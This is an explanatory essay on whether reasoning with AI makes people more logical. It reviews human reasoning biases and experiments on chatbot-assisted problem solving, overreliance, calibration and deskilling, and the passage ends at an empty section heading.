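# Does reasoning with AI make people more logical, and do machines make mistakes that people would not?

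## What "more logical" can mean when a machine helps

People now use AI systems for many kinds of reasoning tasks, such as doing mathematics homework, making a diagnosis, reading a contract or solving a logic puzzle. Many of these systems are language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes text in reply to a written request. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether this help makes people more logical and whether the machines make the same mistakes people would. Neither question can be answered without first defining "logical", which has several meanings.

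### Validity, soundness, coherence, accuracy

Logicians apply the word "logical" to arguments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose that all toasters are made of gold, and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device. Then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound, because both premises are false. An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion, so a true conclusion doesn't prove that anyone reasoned well.

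Most reasoning outside logic classes is looser than this. Stanford University's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* distinguishes deductive arguments from inductive ones, whose premises give some grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms is reasoning inductively, so validity is the wrong test of her reasoning.

Psychologists use two other standards for such cases. Coherence means that a person's beliefs don't contradict each other and that the probabilities fit together. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance is incoherent, whatever the weather does. Accuracy means being right about the world. Campitelli and Labollita (2010), in *Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices*, make the same distinction but call accuracy "correspondence", and one of their tests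 of it was predicting the ratings of chess players. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of none every day is coherent but very inaccurate. Anyone can check her coherence from the forecasts alone, but checking her accuracy also requires observing the weather.

### How people go wrong on their own

Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students problems like this: if no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes?

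The conclusion is obviously true, but it does not follow from the premises. In a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and cheap, non-addictive cigarettes also exist, both premises are true but the conclusion is false, because every addictive thing is a cigarette. The premises do imply that some cigarettes (the cheap ones) are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes.

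Evans and colleagues told the students to treat the information as true and to accept only what necessarily followed. They ran the experiment three times, with these shares of students accepting the conclusion:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
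| Third (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, 92% of students accepted conclusions they believed, whether or not the conclusions were valid. Validity did matter when they disbelieved the conclusion, with 46% accepting valid ones and 8% accepting invalid ones. In the third experiment, stricter instructions said to answer yes if and only if the conclusion followed, but two thirds still accepted invalid conclusions that were believable.

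Evans and colleagues offer one explanation, that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They could not rule out another, that students do not see why a conclusion that is merely compatible with the premises does not follow from them. If the first explanation is right, people are most likely to miss a wrong answer when it sounds right, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

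Another kind of trap is the intuitive lure, a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think 10. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *b* = 0.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

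The problem is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* to measure how well people resist the first response that comes to mind. Of 3,428 respondents, many of them students at selective American universities, 33% got none right and 17% got all three. Researchers still disagree about how much of the score is due to reflection and how much to skill with numbers. The arithmetic is easy, though, and Frederick found that people do much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel, where no tempting answer comes to mind.

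He also asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had wrongly answered 10 cents thought the problem was easier, guessing 92%, compared with 62% among those who had correctly answered 5 cents.

People make a different kind of mistake on the Wason selection task, named after the psychologist Peter Wason. They see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. They must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

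The answer is the D and the 7. A D with anything but a 3 behind it breaks the rule, and so does a 7 with a D behind it. Turning over the 3 is useless, since no letter on its back could break the rule. People tend to pick the D alone, or the D and the 3, which are the cards the rule mentions.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments. With abstract rules like this one, the correct pair made up 19% of the four standard selections they counted. That figure overstates how well people do, because it leaves out all other selections. In one experiment that they work through in full, 20 of 351 participants chose exactly the correct pair. In the pooled data, the correct pair's share was 29% with rules about everyday matters, and 64% when people had to look for someone breaking a rule of conduct, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most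 people see that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. This rule has the same logical form as the one about letters and numbers, so people's mistakes on the abstract version don't come from a general inability to look for counterexamples.

### What helps without a machine

In October 2019, researchers tested the natural advice to slow down on 1,706 people recruited online, using twelve statistical reasoning problems (no syllogisms or cards). They told one group to give the first answer that came to mind, told another to reflect deeply on each problem, and let a control group work at its own pace. The fast group got 52.2% right, the control group 58.9% and the slow group 61.6%.

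Rushing lowered performance by nearly seven points, while slowing down raised it by less than three. The gain is also uncertain, because it was barely significant (p = 0.049) in only one version of the main analysis and was no longer significant after adjusting for how well each participant already knew the relevant rules. A 50-cent bonus for a correct answer had about the same effect as the instruction to reflect.

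Scores differed far more between people who knew the rule behind a problem and people who didn't. At least a day before the main test, the researchers had given everyone plain versions of the same problems, without a tempting wrong answer. In one, people ranked three statements about a woman's car by likelihood: it is green, it has Bluetooth speakers, and it is green and has Bluetooth speakers. Those who put the combination last showed some understanding of the rule that two things together can never be likelier than either one alone. In the control group, people who failed both plain versions of a problem got 26.5% right on the hard versions, while people who passed both got 68.5%.

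Nobody was given a rule in this experiment, so the 42-point gap is between people who already differed and doesn't measure the effect of being given the rule. Part of the gap is general statistical knowledge, since passing the plain questions for an *unrelated* rule was associated with a difference of about 31 points. Still, the matching rule predicted success better than the other rules did, which makes sense because someone who lacks the rule can reflect at length and only apply the wrong idea more carefully.

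Unlike advice to slow down, a language model can show a person the right rule when she needs it. But it can also give her only the answer, and then she may never see the rule.

### Four questions in one word

Asking whether AI makes someone "more logical" runs together at least four things that a researcher would measure separately:

1. Is the person more accurate while the AI is available?
2. Is she more able once it is gone?
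3. Is she better calibrated?
4. Do the person and the AI together decide better than either would alone?

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often she is right. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) gives the usual example of a well-calibrated person, who is right on about 70% of the judgments she makes with 70% confidence. Someone can be well calibrated without being accurate. A person who predicts coin tosses with 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless.

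Whether a person and a machine do better together than either does alone depends on how the person treats the machine's advice. The same person can accept some wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, and reject some correct advice, which they call under-reliance.

In this invented example, a trainee insurance assessor named Ana takes three tests of twenty reasoning problems, all equally hard. In January she works alone, gets 12 right and expects 13. In February she uses a language model, gets 16 right and expects 19. In June, after using the model every day, she takes the test without it, gets 10 right and expects 15.

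Whether the AI has made Ana more logical depends on what is measured. She gets four more problems right with the AI than she did before, and a firm that looked only at this February score would count that as a success. But she gets two fewer right when she works without it. Her calibration is also worse in both conditions, since the gap between the score she expects and the score she gets has grown from one problem to three with the AI and to five without it.

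To answer the question about the pair, we need the AI's score by itself, which Ana never saw. Suppose it was 17. Then Ana with the AI did better than Ana alone but worse than the AI alone. She corrected one of the AI's three wrong answers, accepted the other two, and rejected two of its 17 right answers, which gives 17 + 1 − 2 = 16. If the AI had scored 14 alone, the same February result would have meant that the pair did better than either Ana or the AI alone.

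Ana is an exaggerated example of a pattern Koch describes in a review of other people's experiments, including studies of law-school admission puzzles and school mathematics. Koch argues that AI help weakens the links between the quality of what a person produces, what she understands, how good she thinks she is, and how well her confidence tracks her success. The explanation Koch gives is that people judge themselves by their output, which has improved faster than they have. The review contains no new data, and Koch concedes that the direct evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks. Koch also expects people to be less prone to the pattern if they have some independent check on their ability, such as real expertise or outside feedback.

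### What kind of help

People can use AI in several ways, and there is little reason to expect the same effects from all of them. The bat-and-ball problem is again a useful example, with someone about to write "10 cents".

The machine might just give the answer, 5 cents. If she accepts it, she gets this problem right, but the answer teaches her little and gives her no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one next time.

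An explanation would add the algebra, or the observation that a ten-cent ball makes the total $1.20. She could check that, and perhaps learn from it. But explanations can also mislead, because following one feels much like understanding the problem. Koch cites experiments in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without making them better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. In other experiments Koch cites, explanations helped because they showed people where their own reasoning differed from the machine's.

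The machine could also reply with a question, such as "If the ball costs ten cents, what does the bat cost?" She then corrects the mistake herself, which takes longer, and she may still get it wrong. A question is more likely to improve what she can do later, though it may look like the weakest form of help if one measures only her accuracy with the AI present. Koch points to the school mathematics experiment, where a tutoring version designed to protect learning avoided much of the later loss that came with an ordinary chatbot.

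When the machine criticizes instead, she first commits to 10 cents, and the machine then responds that the difference between bat and ball would be 90 cents, not a dollar. Because she has already answered, she finds out that she was wrong and learns something about her own reliability, which she would not learn from a ready-made answer. But mistaken criticism can lead her to abandon a correct answer.

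The extreme case is full delegation, where she passes the whole bill to the machine and never sees the arithmetic. Her own accuracy on the problem cannot be judged, because she has not attempted it. We can still judge her decision to hand it over and whether she would notice if the total came back wrong.

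## Accuracy on reasoning problems while an AI is available

Ana's February score, the one she gets with the AI available, is the easiest of her scores to collect but hard to interpret. The problems an ordinary chatbot gets wrong may also be the ones people find hard, so it is difficult to tell how its mistakes affect the people who read them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, got around this by randomizing whether the chatbot answered each problem correctly.

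### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Their January 2026 preprint covers three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person answering one problem. Each participant got seven problems of the bat-and-ball type.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a university laboratory, and 238 had a ChatGPT window, running GPT-4o, next to each problem. They could use the window as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation and a confident tone either way. On a problem like the bat and ball, it would give some people the answer 5 cents and others 10 cents.

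People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The chatbot figures include problems on which people never opened the chat. They opened it on 54.4% of the problems where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. These rates were similar, as expected, because people couldn't know in advance whether it was right. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

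People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Confidence didn't fall reliably as the number of wrong answers went up.

The study's design limits what can be concluded from the 31.5%. Shaw and Nave chose how often the chatbot was wrong, so the study doesn't measure how often real chatbots fail on such problems. The chatbot's wrong answer was also always the one that most people think of first, which is about the hardest kind of error to notice. Fewer people would have accepted a less intuitive wrong answer, such as a price of $40 for the ball.

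Pooling all three experiments, Shaw and Nave estimate that the odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This figure is easy to misread because it compares odds, not the share of answers that were correct. In the first experiment, that share was a little more than twice as high when the AI was right (71.0% against 31.5%).

### How good the AI has to be

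People did somewhat better with a chatbot that was wrong on half the problems than with no chatbot. Their accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. The gap between the first two figures is the paper's main result, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot helped overall.

The same numbers give a break-even point. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the problems, and people go on behaving as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

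71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*).

This equals 45.8 when *p* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 0.36, so access would raise accuracy if the AI were right more than about 36% of the time. The estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for unaided accuracy, 42.5% to 49.2%, would by itself put the break-even point anywhere from 28% to 45%.

An AI could help the participants even if it was less accurate than they were, because they rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and only 7.3% of the right ones. They were poor at telling the two apart, but better than chance. If they had copied every answer they looked up, they would have needed an AI at least as accurate as they were, about 46%.

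This calculation's weakness is that it assumes people's behaviour stays fixed. A chatbot that was right only a third of the time would probably lose its users. Shaw and Nave cite earlier research in which people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Someone who stops asking goes back to her unaided score, with neither the gains nor the losses from using the chatbot.

If a chatbot were right 90% of the time, the formula predicts that people would get about 67% of problems right, compared with 90% if they copied every answer. But people who had found a chatbot that reliable would presumably open it more often, which would bring them closer to 90%. They would presumably also check it less, so more of its remaining errors would get through than the experiment suggests. Shaw and Nave tested only one level of reliability, so we can only guess how fast either change would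 happen.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per problem and the rest had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem, which served as the unaided baseline.

Time pressure lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. When people had a chatbot that was right about half the time, it lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%. The chatbot therefore raised accuracy by five or six points whether or not people were under time pressure, while time pressure lowered accuracy by 13 to 14 points in both conditions.

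Shaw and Nave say that a correct AI reduces the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure, based on the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice. Under time pressure, these people got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right, far above what people managed unaided with unlimited time. They got 12.1% right when the chatbot was wrong. The comparison is loose because these people chose to use the chat often and may differ from the others in other ways.

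In the third experiment, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and were immediately told whether each answer was correct. The other 212 got neither money nor feedback. Among people who opened the chat, those with money and feedback rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed more of its correct answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%).

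Shaw and Nave read this as evidence that incentives and feedback reduce uncritical copying without ending it. The override rates do support that. But the same treatment also made people much better at the problems *without* the chatbot, and this changes the picture. The averages and break-even points in this table come from the arithmetic of the previous section:

| Group | Alone | AI right | AI wrong | Average if AI is right half the time | Break-even |
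|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51.3% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 53% |

Compared with working alone, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the ordinary group (42.4 − 30.7) and 18.7 points in the motivated group (64.2 − 45.5). Each person had only one unaided problem, so the difference between those two losses could easily be chance. Still, the table shows no evidence that money and feedback made a wrong answer less harmful. Motivated people rejected more wrong answers, presumably in part because they had solved more of the problems themselves.

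A chatbot that was right half the time was also no longer useful to the motivated group. They scored 63.3% with it and 64.2% without it, which is no real difference. People who reason better on their own need a more accurate AI before it helps them.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave observed what they call "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a task to a tool but keeps thinking. For example, a person might use a calculator for the sums in a tax return and still notice if the total looks absurd. They also treat cognitive surrender as broader than automation bias, the tendency to make particular errors when following an automated aid.

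Surrender and offloading were measured on trials where someone had opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. Following the wrong answer counted as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly counted as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these trials were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer and gave a different wrong one. Money and feedback reduced surrender to 57.9%, while under time pressure it was about 80%.

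This classification infers a state of mind from an answer, so it can mislabel people. Someone who already has 10 cents in mind might open the chat, read "10 cents" and submit it. She would count as having surrendered, even though the AI didn't change her answer. Such cases can't be rare, because people working alone get more than half of these problems wrong, often by giving the same tempting answer.

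The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how often people gave up a correct answer. The chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all problems, but it could only do so on the 52.8% of problems where people opened the chat. Dividing 14.3 by 52.8 suggests that on about 27% of those problems, people were wrong but would have been right without the chatbot. They followed its wrong answer on nearly 80% of them, so most of the time they followed a wrong answer, they would have been wrong anyway.

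But 27% is still a lot. If people would have solved about 46% of those problems alone, the chatbot led them to wrong answers on more than half of the ones they would have gotten right.

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. In their first experiment, someone who opened the chat every time and copied its answer would have scored about 50%, which is higher than 45.8%. Participants also had no reason to expect a failure rate as high as 50%, since nobody had told them that the chatbot was rigged. Someone who had good experiences with ChatGPT could sensibly have trusted it more than herself.

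Deferring to the chatbot makes most sense when its answers are hard to check, but these were easy to check, since adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes a few seconds. People also kept following most of the wrong answers even when they were paid for accuracy and could see their mistakes. This is weaker evidence that deferring was unreasonable than it looks, because each person had only six problems with the chatbot and it was wrong on about three of them, so there was little time to learn that it was unreliable.

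On balance, the experiments show that many people don't check a chatbot's answer even when they could easily do so, and that they get fewer answers right as a result. The experimenters had made the chatbot much less trustworthy than it appeared, so the results don't show that these people were foolish to trust it.

Participants who reported more trust in AI followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. But they rated their trust after the problems, so agreeing with a chatbot seven times may have raised the trust they reported. Participants who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, and those who said they enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong.

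### Law-school problems with an ordinary chatbot

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems than the short reflection problems and planted no errors in the chatbot's answers. Its 246 participants answered 20 multiple-choice logic problems based on the American Law School Admission Test. In one, they had to say what follows from a short argument that a lie detector can be fooled. ChatGPT, again running GPT-4o, was available beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering.

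People using ChatGPT got 12.98 of the 20 problems right on average. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3,543 people averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI, about three and a half points lower. ChatGPT by itself averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so people using it would have done slightly better by submitting its answers unread.

Participants guessed afterwards that they had got 16.5 answers right on average, between three and four too many. They guessed that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7, four too many. They therefore rated themselves working with ChatGPT below ChatGPT alone, so much of their apparent overconfidence may come from overestimating ChatGPT.

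The comparison group in the first experiment came from someone else's study, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with their own comparison group. They told all participants that estimating their own score accurately could earn them a bonus.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right, of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
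| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence when right | 86% | 78% |
| Confidence when wrong | 83% | 73% |

The gain in accuracy held up, at 3.6 points. People again overestimated themselves by nearly four points, but they did so with or without AI. With ChatGPT, their scores and their estimates both rose by about the same amount. Aalto University's press article, published after the work had appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, is headlined *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, but this comparison doesn't support that causal claim.

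Calibration on individual problems may even have improved with ChatGPT. Weighting the confidence figures by how often people were right and wrong gives an average confidence of about 85% with ChatGPT and 75% without it. Accuracy was 67% with ChatGPT and 49% without it, which leaves a gap of roughly 18 points with the AI and 27 without. Using an AI also made people more confident in the first experiment of Shaw and Nave, but there the gap grew from about 20 points without the AI to about 26 with it. The most likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT was right on 68% of the law-school problems and on only half of the rigged ones.

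Using ChatGPT didn't make people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer by the same person, the chance that the person was more confident in the correct one was about 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%. People with ChatGPT were also about ten points more confident in their wrong answers than people without it, which matters if people rely on their confidence to decide whether to double-check.

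Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with more AI literacy judged themselves less accurately. The effect was small and concerned technical understanding of AI, which had a correlation of about 0.2 with overestimation in both experiments, enough to account for some 4% of the differences between people. Practical skill with AI had no reliable link to overestimation. Technical understanding had no relation to how many problems people got right. Participants rated their own literacy, and people who overestimate their logic scores may also overestimate their technical knowledge.

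### A newer system that shows its reasoning

GPT-4o gave these participants an answer and perhaps an explanation. Many newer systems also show a reasoning trace, which is some of the text they generate before answering. If people could follow the trace, they might spot where it goes wrong.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten law-school-style problems. One group saw only GPT-5's answer, and a second also saw a summary of its reasoning. A third saw the complete reasoning trace from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller, openly available system, and had to press a button to see its final answer. The researchers chose the problems so that each system got five of the ten right.

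Neither kind of trace improved accuracy over the answer alone, although the researchers had predicted that any trace would. People with the summary did no better than people with only the answer, though they trusted the AI and enjoyed using it more. People with the complete trace did worse. All three groups substantially overestimated their scores.

The result for the complete trace is hard to interpret because that group differed from the others in more than the length of the text. Its participants used a different system and had to press a button to see the answer, so some may have continued without seeing it. The summary and the bare answer are easier to compare because both groups used GPT-5. The summary's extra text made people like the AI more but did not make them more accurate.

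The experiment doesn't show how much GPT-5 would raise people's scores in ordinary use. It had no group without AI, and the researchers chose the problems so that GPT-5 would fail on half of them.

### Better reasoning or borrowed answers?

Most of the gain in these experiments seems to come from people following the AI's answers rather than reasoning better themselves. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people opened it on 54.4% of the problems and followed it on 92.7% of those, which accounts for 50.4 of the 71.0 percentage points they scored. Anyone who rejected a right answer was wrong, so the remaining 20.6 points must come from the 45.6% of problems on which people never opened the chat. They therefore got about 45% of those problems right, almost exactly what people scored with no chatbot.

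Having an AI available did not improve people's reasoning on the problems they answered themselves. They also don't seem to have saved it for the problems they found hard. If they had, the problems they kept should have been easier for them, and they should have got more than 45% of those right. This fits Frederick's finding that people who give the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem think it is easy, since people who think a problem is easy have no reason to ask for help.

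Some people surely read the chatbot's explanation, understood it and accepted the answer for good reasons. But people also accepted four out of five of its wrong answers, and the explanations it gave for those must have been flawed.

The law-school scores in the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues also clustered near the AI's. The highest score was 16 out of 20, which 22 people got. Another 55 got 15 and 59 got 14, so more than half of the sample scored within about two points of ChatGPT's own average. Scores vary much more when people reason for themselves. When describing how they had used the chatbot, 59% reported something close to pasting in the question and taking the answer. The interface encouraged this by providing a button to copy the problem and requiring everyone to send a message. Still, if people's scores follow the AI's this closely, a stronger AI will raise them further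 without anyone reasoning any better.

Using an AI's answer is fine if the answer is all a person needs. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who wants to know what the ball costs is better off getting the correct answer, 5 cents, from an AI than reaching the wrong answer, 10 cents, on her own.

The best evidence that an AI can improve people's reasoning itself comes from an experiment in which it asked some participants questions instead of giving them its verdict. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 210 people judge whether statements were logically valid. One group got the AI's assessment with an explanation, another got the explanation rephrased as a question, and a third got no feedback. As an invented example, suppose a statement says that a town should close its skate park because a skater once broke a window. The explaining AI would reply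 that one broken window doesn't show that the park is a danger. The questioning AI would ask, "If one skater broke a window, does it follow that the park is a danger?"

People who got questions were significantly better at recognising the flawed statements than people in either of the other groups, and they were keener to check the information elsewhere. The questions still helped them by pointing to the weak step, but gave no verdict to copy, so they had to make the last inference themselves.

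This is one experiment on one kind of task, and it measured people while the questions were in front of them. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guide that recommends the technique, also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire. Ideally, people who have learned to ask "does that follow?" would keep asking it when the AI is gone. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to hope they would. Its 628 participants became better at deciding on their own when the AI explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably make, compared with when it only justified its choice.

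## Reasoning ability after the AI is taken away

Working on her own, Ana got 12 of 20 problems right in January and 10 in June, after using AI every day in between. Those scores don't show that the AI made her worse, because she might have had a bad day or done just as badly without it. To find out, researchers need to compare AI users with people who did the same work without AI.

The usual experiment has three stages. First, everyone takes a test without help. Then everyone practises, and the researchers give a randomly chosen group access to an AI. Finally, the researchers remove the AI and test everyone again. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them on the last test that is too large to be explained by chance should come from how they practised.

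People who practise alone usually improve, so a group that used AI can score lower than them on the final test and still be better than it was at the start. Most of these experiments measure how much learning people missed, rather than whether they lost a skill.

The most common explanation for a poor score on the last test is that people practise less when they get help. Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. To solve it, a person has to find a common denominator, subtract to get 3/8, multiply to get 15/48 and reduce that to 5/16. Someone who types "answer?" into a chat window gets 5/16 without practising any of these steps for the next problem. If this explanation is right, people who hand over more of the work should do worse on the last test, and asking for hints should do less harm than asking for answers.

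### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, and 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so its help was accurate. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

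On those last three problems, people who had used the AI got 57% right and people who had worked alone got 74%. The AI group also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% for the group that worked alone.

Liu and colleagues admit a flaw in this comparison. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the group without AI. It probably removed the weakest people from the group without AI but not from the AI group.

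This flaw could explain the whole gap. If everyone who was dropped had scored zero on the last three problems, the averages for all who started would be about 54% without AI (74 × 120 / 163) and 55% with it. That assumption is extreme, but the first experiment still proves little by itself.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the problem by giving everyone three easy fractions before any AI appeared and excluding people based on their answers. The two groups lost similar shares of their members, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The AI group got 71% right on the last three problems and the other group 77%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the other group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

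Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group how they had used it:

| Group in the second experiment | People | Right on last three | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI, and people who asked for answers did much worse. The displacement explanation predicts this, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who ignored the AI scored 89%, 12 points higher than people who never had it, although both groups practised in much the same way. Those who ignored it were probably already better at fractions, or keener. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested. The groups had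 done about equally well on the three easy problems, but that is weak evidence that they were equally able to solve harder ones.

The third experiment used reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the other group got 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of them, compared with 1% for the other group, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

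People probably tried less hard once the AI was gone. Help with five questions, in a session of about 13 minutes, is unlikely to have damaged anyone's ability to read. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary work starts to feel slow. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist. The test came immediately after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether their reluctance would have lasted until the next day.

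### Hints unless someone asks for the answer

In those experiments, GPT-5 would give a full solution at the first request. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fraction task with 704 people and an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only if someone explicitly asked for it.

People who had practised with this assistant got 62% right on the final test, compared with 65% for those who had practised without AI. The difference wasn't significant. Fewer than 40% of the AI group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI group said they had used the AI mainly for answers.

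The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. Maier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, so their new experiment could easily have missed a loss of 0.20, the size Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment. The new result is compatible with a substantial loss, no loss, or even a modest gain.

Maier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would hand less of the work to the AI if they saw how they were using it. After each practice problem, some participants read a short AI-written note on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The note didn't tell them to ask for less help. Across the groups that had the assistant, people who got these notes asked for fewer complete answers and scored about 66% on the final test, compared with about 60% for people who didn't get them.

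The evidence that the notes helped is weak. Both effects were significant in tests that looked only for a benefit (p = 0.026 and p = 0.030), but the ordinary 95% interval for the test scores is consistent with no effect. The people who got notes also did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so at best the notes made up for a loss that the experiment did not clearly show.

Other participants earned 10 points for working on a problem alone or with guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. The points were worth no money. These participants used the assistant less often but did no better on the test, so using AI less is apparently not enough to teach people fractions.

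### Logic puzzles with a price on help

Another way to vary how much people rely on an AI is to deduct points for using it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, with or without help for 20 minutes, and then alone again for about eight minutes. The AI was simulated by a button that always revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned a point for each correct puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for each press.

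| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | none | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

Every group improved, and final accuracy did not differ between them (p = 0.91), but the cheap-help group was slower at the end than the group without AI (p of about 0.01). In the table, more help goes along with smaller gains, but the evidence for two of the contrasts is weaker. The difference in requests and the difference between gains of 1.95 and 1.32 are significant only at the 10% level on one-sided tests.

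Wu and colleagues then measured the share of time on each puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help, while help was available. Suppose two people each ask for help once on a puzzle that takes them 100 seconds, one after 90 seconds and the other after 10. Both made one request, but the first worked alone for 90% of the time and the second for only 10%.

The share of time people spent working alone predicted how much they improved, while the number of requests did not once starting ability was taken into account. This supports the displacement explanation better than a count of requests could. But people again chose how long to think before asking for help, and those who thought for longer may have been more interested in the puzzles. The estimate of 0.125 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost zero (0.002) to 0.246. Of the 82 people who could have asked for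 help, 33 never did.

### At school and on a learning platform

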